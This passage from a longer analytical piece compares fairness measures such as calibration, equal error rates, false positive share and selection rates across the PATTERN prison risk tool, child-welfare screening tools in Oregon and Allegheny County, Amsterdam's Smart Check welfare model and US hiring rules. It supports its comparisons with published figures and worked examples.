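| Group | Number of men | Base rate | Share flagged | FPR | FNR | PPV | Reoffending compared with white men at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,869 | 43.2% | 38.0% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.72 | – |
| Black | 14,750 | 50.0% | 59.1% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 6.6 points lower |
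| Hispanic | 7,514 | 42.3% | 39.2% | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 1,421 | 72.4% | 65.3% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 582 | 27.7% | 26.0% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 9.3 points lower |

All four differences in the last column are statistically significant, so the scale failed the institute's preferred test for every group compared with white men. Unlike COMPAS, it also did worse for Black men on the measures used by both sides of the COMPAS dispute. The flag was wrong for 34% of flagged Black men and 28% of flagged white men. Among men who did not reoffend, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to be flagged.

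The average also understates the differences near the cutoff that matters, between low and medium risk. The counts in the National Institute of Justice's appendix imply that 55% of Black men with a medium score reoffended, against 63% of white men. Among men with a low score, the rates were 30% and 32%. An earlier analysis of the women's general scale, using releases from fiscal 2014 and 2015, also found a larger gap near the cutoff. Black women at the old cutoff between low and medium reoffended about 10 percentage points less often than white women, compared with an average difference of about 6 points across the scale.

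The problem has grown for Black men. Among men released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, the difference at equal scores was half a point and not statistically significant. It was 2 points among those released in 2016, 3 points in 2017 and 6.6 points in 2019. The agency suggests that changes in each group's arrest rates over time may have contributed. A tool can evidently pass this test when its developers check it and fail a few years later, which supports the Wisconsin court's warning that such tools need constant monitoring. The women's scale overpredicted Black women's risk from the start, so changes over time do not explain the results for them. By 2019 the difference was 7.9 points.

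The men's violent scale erred in the opposite direction, underpredicting Black men's risk. At equal scores, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men to have a new violent arrest. The scale still had a much higher false positive rate for Black men, 47% against 29%. Passing the differential prediction test would therefore require raising Black men's scores, while equalizing false positive rates would require roughly the opposite change.

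### How much of the gap comes from base rates

Chouldechova's equation can show how much of the difference between the false positive rates of 19% and 41% on the men's general scale is explained by base rates. The table gives the equation's three terms and the false positive rate they produce. The middle row combines the Black base rate with the white PPV and false negative rate. The calculation uses unrounded figures.

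| | Odds of reoffending | Wrong flags per correct flag | Share of reoffenders flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Black base rate, white PPV and FNR | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Black men | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

If the scale's flags had been as accurate for Black men as for white men, and it had flagged the same share of those who reoffended in each group, the difference in base rates would have given Black men a false positive rate of about 25%. That accounts for 6 points of the 22-point gap. The rest arises because flags were less accurate for Black men and because the scale flagged a larger share of the Black men who reoffended.

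PATTERN wrongly flagged Black men more often and missed more white reoffenders largely because it applied one cut-off to two different sets of scores. The average score was 43 for Black men and 30 for white men. White men's scores were also more spread out, and a fifth of them were at the minimum level, compared with 4% of Black men. The cut-off of 40 was just below the average for Black men, so it picked up most of those who reoffended, along with many people of middling risk who did not. It was well above the average for white men, so it missed more reoffenders and wrongly flagged fewer people. Overall, 50% of Black men reoffended and PATTERN flagged 59%, while 43% of white men reoffended and it flagged 38%.

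Passing the institute's test would have narrowed the gap in false positive rates only a little. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that if Black men at each of the four risk levels had reoffended as often as white men at that level, their PPV would have been 72%, the same as for white men, but their false positive rate would still have been 37%. By this estimate, about 18 of the 22 points come from differences in the two groups' score distributions (which include the effect of different base rates), and about 4 come from overprediction.

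Goel and colleagues' central argument is that if a score measures risk correctly, and one group has more people near or above the cutoff, that group will have a higher false positive rate under any rule that treats people of equal risk alike. The results for Native American men support this argument. Their error rates are almost identical to those of Black men, so an auditor who compared only those rates would find almost nothing wrong. But the scale overpredicts Black men's risk and underpredicts Native American men's risk by a wide margin. More than half of the Native American men rated minimum or low risk reoffended.

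The argument assumes that scores measure risk correctly, but those on PATTERN's general scales do not. The base rate was 34% for white women and 27% for Black women. The equation shows that if Black women had had the same PPV and false negative rate as white women, their false positive rate would have been about 8%, below white women's 11%. Their actual rate was 13%. Hispanic men's base rate was within one percentage point of white men's, so the incompatibility theorem explains hardly any difference between the two groups, yet the scale was less accurate for Hispanic men on all three measures. A gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of bias, but an agency that wants to attribute the gap to different base rates first has to show that its scores mean the same thing for every group.

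### Moving the line in 2022

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general scales, from 35 points to 39 for women. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the department wanted to let more prisoners earn extra credits, reduce racial and ethnic disparities, and keep the levels consistent with public safety. Disparities in who qualified as lower-risk shrank for every group except Hispanic women, whose rate relative to white women's did not change.

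Moving the cutoffs brought PATTERN closer to equal selection rates, which the research agency had said could differ between groups without indicating bias. It did not improve the measure the agency had put first, whether a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. A cutoff changes how many people are above it but not how often people with a given score reoffend, and the department acknowledged that the change "will not directly correct" differential prediction.

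False positive rates fell and false negative rates rose after the line was raised. Among men released in fiscal 2017, the general scale with the old line had false positive rates of 50% for Black men and 24% for white men. Among those released in 2019, the rates with the new line were 41% and 19%, so the rate for Black men was still slightly more than twice the rate for white men. False negative rates rose by 9 points for both groups, to 23% for Black men and 37% for white men. These were different sets of prisoners, so the new line may not account for all of the change. But a higher line would be expected to shift the rates this way, because it makes more men eligible for the extra credits, including both those who would reoffend and those who would not.

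The new cut-offs are the same for all races. PATTERN already has separate scales and cut-offs for men and women. The consultants thought that separate scales by race would probably also be more accurate, but that using race would raise constitutional concerns. From the 2014 and 2015 data, they calculated that matching Native American men's predictions to white men's would require adding about 15 points to every Native American man's score. Giving scores an equal meaning in this way would make many prisoners ineligible for the extra credits because of their race.

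### Arrests as a measure of reoffending

All of these tests compare scores with arrests and returns to custody. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that arrests reflect policing practices more reliably than crime. It cited studies of racial discrimination in traffic stops and searches, and noted that many arrests never lead to a conviction. People supervised after release can also return to prison for breaking the conditions of their supervision, without committing a new crime. The ACLU argued that no one could settle whether PATTERN was fair until the Justice Department dealt with these problems.

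As with COMPAS, a score that is calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime. Suppose that half of the Black men and half of the white men with a certain score commit a new offence, and that police arrest 80% of those Black offenders and 60% of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates will be 40% for Black men and 30% for white men, so the score will seem to underpredict Black men's risk even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

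This reasoning affects PATTERN's two scales for men differently. On the general scale, Black men had fewer new arrests than white men with the same score. If police were also more likely to arrest Black men for the same conduct, the true overprediction is larger than 6.6 points. On the violent scale, biased arrests could explain some or all of the apparent underprediction. The ACLU cited research that casts doubt on even violent arrests as a measure of violent crime.

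Missing records may explain part of the result for Native Americans. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly were not required to send arrest information to the national law enforcement network. A Native American prisoner's recorded criminal history could therefore be incomplete, and the score would then understate the prisoner's risk. Better reporting might gradually correct this.

Several groups at the department's 2022 consultation, including the ACLU, wanted PATTERN to predict convictions instead of arrests. The department had rejected this in 2020 because it lacked the data and because other federal agencies defined reoffending much as PATTERN did, which made results easier to compare. The ACLU thought neither reason justified keeping people in prison longer. As an interim step, it proposed that PATTERN stop counting returns to federal custody for minor offences and breaches of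 supervision. This would need no conviction data, since the department should already know why people return.

The Bureau has since moved towards the critics' position. In September 2023 it announced a project with a data science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a measure of reconviction. The National Institute of Justice expected that this might remove some of the differential prediction, but did not know when the data would be ready. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data. Predicting convictions would exclude arrests that prosecutors drop or cannot prove. It would do less to correct for offences that police never detect, because people who are not arrested are unlikely to be convicted. The measure would also depend more on prosecutors' decisions.

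### Calibration with poor information

A score can pass the differential prediction test even when it contains little information about one of the groups. Imagine two groups of 100 prisoners, each with 50 people who have a 20% risk of reoffending and 50 who have an 80% risk. In the first group, the tool has good records and gives people their correct risks. In the second, the records don't distinguish lower-risk people from higher-risk ones, so the tool gives everyone 50%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, because the people with each score reoffend at the predicted rate. But a cut-off at 40% flags everyone in the second group, including all 50 people who will not reoffend. In the first group, it flags 10 of the 50 people who will not reoffend.

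The base rates here are equal, so the difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the quality of the information. This is a serious weakness in using calibration as the only test. It also qualifies the claim that such differences mostly reflect the populations being scored, because a developer can create them by choosing crude predictors. A dishonest developer could even do this deliberately, by leaving out facts that would show which members of a disfavoured group are low risk.

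Checking how well a tool ranks people within each group can reveal the problem. In the example, the tool ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender 80% of the time in the first group, counting ties as half, but only 50% of the time in the second, which is no better than chance. When the consultants ran this check on the men's general scale, the figure was 80% for white men, 75% for Black men and 73% for Native American men. PATTERN is therefore far from the extreme case, but it is worse at separating reoffenders from non-reoffenders among Black men than among white men. The information in the score may be poorer for Black men, or their risks may really be more alike and so harder to rank. Their scores are less spread out than white men's, which is consistent with either explanation.

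### Why the tool stayed in use

The National Institute of Justice called differential prediction its leading concern about PATTERN, but did not treat failing the test for it as a reason to withdraw the tool. It noted that the professional standards behind the test do not strictly require parity between groups. When groups differ, the standards call for further study of the causes. A prison agency has a limited stock of records to draw on, so it cannot replace a biased item as easily as makers of school tests, who can write a new question.

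Correcting PATTERN's bias is harder because its reviewers compare five groups, while most research on risk scores compares only Black and white people. The tool overpredicts risk for some groups and underpredicts it for others. The consultants tried adjusting the points for the items that contributed most to the differences. This reduced the bias in some comparisons, but a change that helps a group whose risk is overpredicted can increase the error for one whose risk is underpredicted. In 2022 the agency consulted eight outside experts, including Skeem, Lowenkamp, Goel and Mayson, about other data and models. One of the eight, the statistician Greg Ridgeway, joined the review team in 2023.

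These difficulties are real, and without the tool, staff might rely on their own judgment, which nobody tests. But the department never said how large a difference in outcomes between groups with the same score would be too large. So when the annual review finds that overprediction of Black men's risk has worsened, as it did in 2024, no particular response is required.

The next review, due to cover people released in fiscal 2020, was to be the first to include prisoners whom the Bureau had scored with PATTERN before release. In January 2026, GAO still described the August 2024 review as the most recent. It also noted that the department's separate duty to report to Congress on the Act had expired in 2025. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy issued that May, keeps PATTERN as the risk tool and states that it "objectively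 assesses" a prisoner's current level of risk.

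## Equal error rates in child protection and welfare checks

The National Institute of Justice put calibration first for the federal prisons, but in 2019 Oregon's Department of Human Services chose equal error rates as its definition of fairness for a score that helps staff screen reports of child abuse. It gave each racial and ethnic group its own cut-offs to bring the rates closer together. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose tool Oregon had used as a model, made no such correction. Amsterdam tried to equalise a related measure in a tool for checking welfare applications, and abandoned the tool after a live pilot.

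### Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Oregon, a screener decides whether the state should investigate. Screeners sent 51% of 85,974 reports for investigation in 2018, up from 43% of 67,466 in 2012. Their decisions did not separate the cases well. Within two years, 13% of the reports they sent for investigation had led to a child's removal from home, compared with 8% of the reports they turned away.

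The Safety at Screening Tool used more than 180 items from child welfare records to give each child two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated the chance that the state would remove the child within two years if it investigated the report. The other estimated the chance of a later investigation if it did not. A score of 3 or 4 meant an above-average chance. Oregon DHS trained a separate model for each score because its records show only what happened after the decision staff actually made. Screeners saw the scores after entering the details of a report and could disregard them. The rollout began with 11 screeners in December 2018, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. By July 2019, about 90% of screeners had completed training and were using the tool.

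Unlike COMPAS and PATTERN, the tool used race as an input. The agency argued that leaving race out would achieve little, because other inputs can stand in for it. For example, if Black children tend to have more past reports, the number of reports partly indicates a child's race.

Oregon DHS called equal error rates "Error Rate Balance" and counted a high rating as a flag. The agency preferred this measure partly because it covers both possible outcomes, while the alternatives it listed cover one or neither. Predictive parity doesn't limit how often low ratings are wrong, so a tool could satisfy it and still miss many more endangered children in one group than in another.

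That is a good argument against predictive parity, but not against a stricter version that also requires low ratings to be right equally often in every group. Two of the agency's researchers, Purdy and Glass, considered the stricter version in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a paper on a related tool that predicts whether children who return to their families from foster care will be back in care within a year. They preferred equal error rates because, among children with the same outcome, the chance of an error then does not depend on race. They argued that the stricter version lets a model use race wherever race improves the prediction.

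This is a surprising argument for a procedure that itself uses race to set cut-offs. Purdy and Glass replied that methods without explicit group rules also treat groups differently, through hidden changes to the model, and do less to close the gaps. They defended the different treatment as serving the department's commitment to equity, but did not examine whether it was legal.

### How separate cut-offs redistributed the errors

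Oregon DHS measured progress by comparing the four groups two at a time. For each of the six pairs, it divided the lower false positive rate by the higher one, then did the same with false negative rates. The balance score is the smallest of these 12 ratios. It equals 1 if all groups have identical error rates and falls towards 0 as the worst disparity grows. For the removal model, separate cut-offs raised the score from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy, the share of all ratings that were right, fell from 81% to 79%.

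| Group code | FPR before | FPR after | FNR before | FNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BL | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| HS | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| NV | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| WA | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All children | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The agency published these codes without explaining them. Purdy and Glass use BL for Black children and NV for children who are Native American or covered by the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law on the custody of Native American children. HS presumably means Hispanic, and WA probably means white, perhaps combined with Asian.

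Before the correction, the worst disparity was between Native American and Black children. Among children who were not later removed, the tool gave high ratings to 34% of Native American children and 15% of Black children. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 21%. Native American families faced fewer mistaken high ratings, but the tool missed more of the Native American children whom the state later removed, 30% instead of 24%. For Black families, mistaken high ratings rose and missed removals fell. The balance score counts the changes in both groups as the same kind of progress, but whether Black children gained depends on how one weighs the harm of a needless investigation against the harm of a missed case.

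It also ignores the overall level of error. False positive rates rose in three of the four groups, and a tool that raised every group's rate to 27% would have had a perfect score on that half of the test. About 7% of the children in the agency's historical data were removed within two years. In a group of 10,000 children with that base rate, based on the overall error rates in the table, the tool would catch about 28 more of the 700 children who were later removed, but it would also give about 370 more children mistaken high ratings. Stricter cut-offs could probably have balanced the rates about as well with fewer extra high ratings, so the increase comes partly from the chosen level of caution and not from equalising itself.

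Moving a group's cut-off lowers one error rate and raises the other, so a single cut-off usually cannot match both rates across groups. After the correction, the tool missed 30% of later removals among both Native American and WA children, but the false positive rate was still 27% for Native American children and 20% for WA children. The gap remained because the model was worse at telling Native American children apart by risk, and changing the cut-off could not fix that. Making both rates exactly equal would have required changing some children's scores at random, which makes the tool less accurate for the better-predicted groups. Purdy and Glass ruled this out because staff and others involved would not accept chance as the reason for a child's score.

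### What a risk rating means after the correction

Across all children, the correction hardly changed what a score meant. The state removed 55% of children with a corrected removal score of 4, compared with 56% of those with an uncorrected score of 4. Oregon DHS did not publish these figures by race, but the related tool for children returning from foster care shows the effect within groups.

Purdy and Glass searched for cut-offs that minimised

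(1 − w) × (1 − B) + w × C,

where B is the balance score, C is the share of children whose rating changes, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the search considers only equal error rates, and at w = 1 it leaves everyone's rating alone. They tried 101 values of w, each on 200 random samples of the data, and chose the cut-offs that gave the best balance. The table shows the line between below-average and above-average risk. Before the correction it stood at a predicted risk of 12.8% for everyone.

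| Group | Base rate of failed returns | Cut-off after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.7% | 14.6% |
| Native American or covered by the Act | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| White | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | 14.1% | 11.0% |

A child with a predicted risk of 13% now gets an above-average rating if white or Hispanic, and a below-average rating if Black or Native American. At the line between these two ratings, the balance score rose from 0.61 to 0.82, and accuracy fell from 71% to 70%. Across all three lines, fewer than 5% of ratings changed. Purdy and Glass acknowledged that these results may be optimistic because they tested the new cut-offs on the same data they had used to choose them.

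Adjusting the tool to equalise error rates reduced its calibration and predictive parity. Suppose every group had exactly the overall error rates at the threshold for an above-average rating, 28% for false positives and 37% for false negatives. Given the base rates in the table, an above-average rating would then mean a 37% chance of a failed return for a Black child and a 27% chance for a Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian child. As with any uncalibrated score, this would give staff a reason to interpret the same rating differently by race. Purdy and Glass recognised this danger and relied on training to address it.

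Training is a weak safeguard because a full explanation of the correction would also show staff how to undo it. Oregon DHS had limited the screening scores to four levels partly because it feared that screeners with a finer scale would apply their own thresholds to different groups. But without a full explanation, staff would still believe that a score of 3 means the same for every child.

### Why Oregon dropped the tool

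On 19 May 2022 the department told staff by email that it would stop using the screening tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported that the aim was to reduce disparities in the state's choice of families to investigate. A spokesman told them the tool could not work with the state's new screening process, Structured Decision Making, and declined to discuss any disparities that led to the change.

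The same spokesman said in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022) that the new process relies on information about the particular family and would not use a score calculated from aggregate records. He denied that the department dropped the tool because of racially biased results or that press coverage had influenced the decision. The department announced the decision weeks after reporters published criticism of the Allegheny tool. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had also contacted the department about racial bias. The tool for children returning from foster care was already on hold because of inadequate data.

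None of these reasons concerns equal error rates as a measure, so the withdrawal doesn't show that group-specific cut-offs failed, though there is also little evidence that they succeeded. The balance score came from historical records. The department had hoped to see a smaller racial imbalance in removals by the end of 2019, but at the same time it had merged its local hotlines into one and hired about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. It warned in its brief that the effect of any single change might be hard to identify.

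### The uncorrected tool in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses records of earlier reports, courts, jail, births and other county services, but not race. Screeners see one score from 1 to 20 for the family, based on the highest-scoring child. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child young enough to qualify, the county investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. These rules apply only to reports of neglect and similar concerns, because state law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse.

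Allegheny County uses the same cut-offs for every group. Purdy and Glass wrote in 2020 that child welfare agencies outside Oregon either ignored the fairness of their tools or audited them without correcting anything. The county therefore accepted whatever error rates its model and those cut-offs produced.

Critics objected first to the tool's recommendations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that the tool by itself would have sent two-thirds of Black children for investigation, compared with about half of other children. The Associated Press publicised their work in April 2022. The county called the research "hypothetical" because staff could always override the tool. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reported that staff overrides narrowed the gap.

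The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of data and model weights that the county supplied, focuses on the tool's design choices, such as giving each family a single score. If three children score 5, 10 and 18, the family counts as high risk, even when the report concerns only the child who scored 5. Scored individually, Black and non-Black children received most scores about equally often. Under the county's family rule, 33% of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20% of others. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. The county's developers had mostly published accuracy figures for individual children, although screeners never saw individual scores.

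The auditors also questioned the model's inputs. In 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of others, someone in the family had a juvenile probation record, which the model counted no matter how old it was. A county jail record affected 65% of Black households and 40% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, the chance that it ranked a child who was later removed above one who was not fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Among families with such a record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. The county could therefore have had a model that was nearly as accurate and affected these families less. Comparing error rates for a finished tool would not reveal this option.

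The auditors declined to call the tool fair or unfair by any measure. The tool predicts removals, which are the county's own actions, and it can influence them by affecting which families investigators visit. In their view, this makes it unclear what counts as an error. The objection also applies to Oregon's balance score, which counted a child as correctly rated if the state later removed that child.

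### Whether racial gaps grew or shrank in Allegheny

All of this criticism concerns the score, but a county deciding whether to use one also needs to know how its screeners would behave without it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to September 2019, before and after the tool's introduction. They calculated the score that the newest version of the tool would have given each report from 2013 onwards, including those that screeners had handled without it.

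Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After its introduction, that gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the reports. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and children's ages, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points, or 48%, afterward. The gap shrank most among reports scoring 18 to 20, falling by 6 points from about 9. The rule that made investigation the default covered most of these reports.

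In a simple comparison over time, the effect of some other reform could look like an effect of the tool. To account for this in removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, since the county had to investigate them whatever their score. They measured how much the racial gap in removals changed for neglect reports and subtracted the change for abuse reports. By this method, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. They could not do the same for decisions to investigate, because the county investigated every abuse report both before and after the tool was introduced. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, though the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

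These results are consistent with the Carnegie Mellon calculation, which compared screeners using the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners before and after they had the tool. Screeners can moderate the tool's recommendations and still treat the two groups more alike than they did without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that individual screeners varied less after the tool was introduced, and that the racial gap was smaller among children with the same apparent risk of later removal.

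Rittenhouse and colleagues also calculated what they call false positive and false negative rates, but they divided the number of errors by all reports, not just the reports with a given outcome.

| Share of all neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Not investigated, removal within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

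Both kinds of error became less common for both groups, which supports the claim that greater equality did not make children less safe. But the racial gap in unneeded investigations fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 points, and the gap in missed removals stayed at 1.5 points. An official who judged the tool by the racial gaps in errors would therefore see much less progress than one who compared investigation rates.

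Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues consider this consistent with the tool having disproportionately added high-risk white families to the county's investigations, although missed cases fell by about 0.3 percentage points in both groups. If they are right, part of the gain in equality came from investigating more white families rather than fewer Black families. People who see investigations as protection will welcome this, but those who see them as surveillance may not.

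Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, so independent confirmation would be useful. An earlier outside evaluation found smaller effects. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) summarises it as showing no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups, and a slight fall in the number of children whom screeners correctly turned away. That evaluation followed cases for only 17 months, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment that gave child protection workers access to a risk score at random. This design is less vulnerable to other changes over time. As Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the results, access reduced children's hospital stays for injuries and racial gaps in contact with the agency. But only 4% of the children were Black,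 and the score came without a default to investigate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began with a stronger commitment to fairness than Allegheny County, and it had reason to be careful. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts how a childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government after an algorithm helped cause false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. The city wanted a model that would send fewer welfare applications for investigation, find problems in a larger share of those it sent, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the city's caseworkers.

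Smart Check scored applications on 15 items, including housing, income, assets and past benefits, but not nationality or gender. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in a public register, an employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on benefits. An investigation could still be distressing, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

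Amsterdam gave journalists its code and documents, and ran tests for them on data it could not share under privacy law. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in 2025, describes four measures that give different assessments of the model's first version.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
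| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

A larger share of flags were wrong for Dutch applicants, while the other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which it called the false positive share. It reasoned that groups should bear the burden of needless investigations equally. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure concerned the model's efficiency, not its effect on vulnerable groups.

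The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but equalising one does not equalise the other. They are related by

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

The figures in the table imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications deserved investigation. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7%, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch person with a sound application would have remained more likely to face a needless investigation. The shares would have matched only because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications in these data. The false positive share also leaves out the problem cases that a model misses, which Oregon's measure counted.

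### The correction and the live pilot

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases, as they were more likely to needlessly investigate women than men and slightly favoured non-Dutch applicants over Dutch ones.

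Amsterdam changed the weight of past cases in the model's training data instead of setting separate cut-offs. If investigators had found problems in 40 of 100 Western and 60 of 100 non-Western applications, counting each Western problem case as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83 would give 50 in both groups. Swapping the weights for the sound applications would give 50 in both groups as well. The model could then no longer learn from the data that non-Western applicants are more likely to have problems. Officials need to know people's nationality to reweight the data but not to score new applications, whereas Oregon's method requires each person's group every time.

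On the test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost the same. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in presenting such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. The incompatibility proofs show that certain measures cannot all be fully met, but not that improving one must always worsen another. In Oregon's reunification tool, balancing error rates also brought the groups' selection rates closer together. In Amsterdam, the disparities ran in opposite directions, so shrinking one widened the other.

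In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, a reversal of the earlier bias by nationality. The number of investigations rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

Flags probably increased because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applications. Investigators had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports could not identify why the bias reversed. The correction had removed a pattern found in past investigations, and the pilot gave no reason to think that the same pattern held among new applicants. Because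 the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city also could not compare the two on the same applications.

In late November 2023 Amsterdam announced that it would shelve Smart Check. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the journalists' account, says the city had followed recommended practice at great expense and still found its system neither fair nor effective. Unlike the US Justice Department with PATTERN, the city treated failure on its own measures as a reason to stop. Its register now lists the tool as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot finding that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

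## Equal selection rates in hiring law and New York City's bias audits

Oregon's child welfare agency could compare error rates because it had records of what happened to children whether or not it investigated their families. Employers have no record of how the people they reject would have done the job. American hiring law therefore focuses on who gets selected. Since 1978, federal guidelines have treated a large gap in selection rates as a reason to check whether a hiring test predicts job performance. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, makes employers publish selection rates for their hiring software but requires no evidence about job performance.

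### Why nobody can count the wrongly rejected

A hiring test predicts good job performance, and a flag means selection. A false negative is a capable applicant whom the employer turned away. Suppose 500 white and 300 Black people apply for a job, and the employer hires everyone who passes the test and reviews the hires' work a year later.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 300 |
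| Hired | 250 | 105 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Hired and did the job well | 200 | 84 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Rejected | 250 | 195 |
| Rejected but capable | unknown | unknown |

The employer knows the selection rates at once and the positive predictive value after a year, but it can never calculate the error rates, because it doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed. If 50 of the rejected white applicants and 21 of the rejected Black applicants would have done well, the test missed 20% of the capable people in each group. If instead 78 of the rejected Black applicants would have done well, it missed 48% of the capable Black applicants. The employer's records would be the same in both cases. The employer can't calculate the false positive rate either, since that depends on how many rejected applicants would have done badly.

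An employer could fill this gap by hiring some people regardless of their scores and following their work, but few would accept the cost.

### The four-fifths rule and proof of job performance

Four federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The 80% threshold for impact ratios, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Guidelines. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and that it is not the legal standard for discrimination.

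In the example, the impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.70. The employer would have had to hire 120 Black applicants instead of 105 to reach 0.80. Because it fell short, it has to validate the test, that is, show that the test is related to the job. It could compare test scores with supervisors' later ratings, or show that the test is a sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.

The missing outcomes also limit a study based on ratings, because all 355 people with ratings passed the test. The employer can check whether higher passing scores go with better work, but not whether people just below the pass mark would have done worse. A link between scores and performance also does not establish calibration. Under the Guidelines, employers should check, where technically feasible, whether a group's lower scores correspond to weaker performance.

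A valid test can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose a different test predicts performance equally well and would lead the employer to hire 232 white and 123 Black applicants, again 355 in all. The selection rates would be 46% and 41%, and the impact ratio 0.88. Applicants could argue that the employer should have used that test. The employer could not add points to Black applicants' scores, because Congress banned such adjustments in 1991.

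This sequence avoids the conflict between equal selection rates and accurate prediction because it never requires both. If the impact ratio is 0.80 or higher, the agencies will generally not ask whether the test predicts anything, so an employer could hire at random. If the ratio is lower, the employer has to justify the test, but a valid test can stay in use even though the gap remains, unless someone identifies a better alternative. This is reasonable given what employers can observe, but it does little for capable people whom a bad test rejects, unless their group also has a low selection rate.

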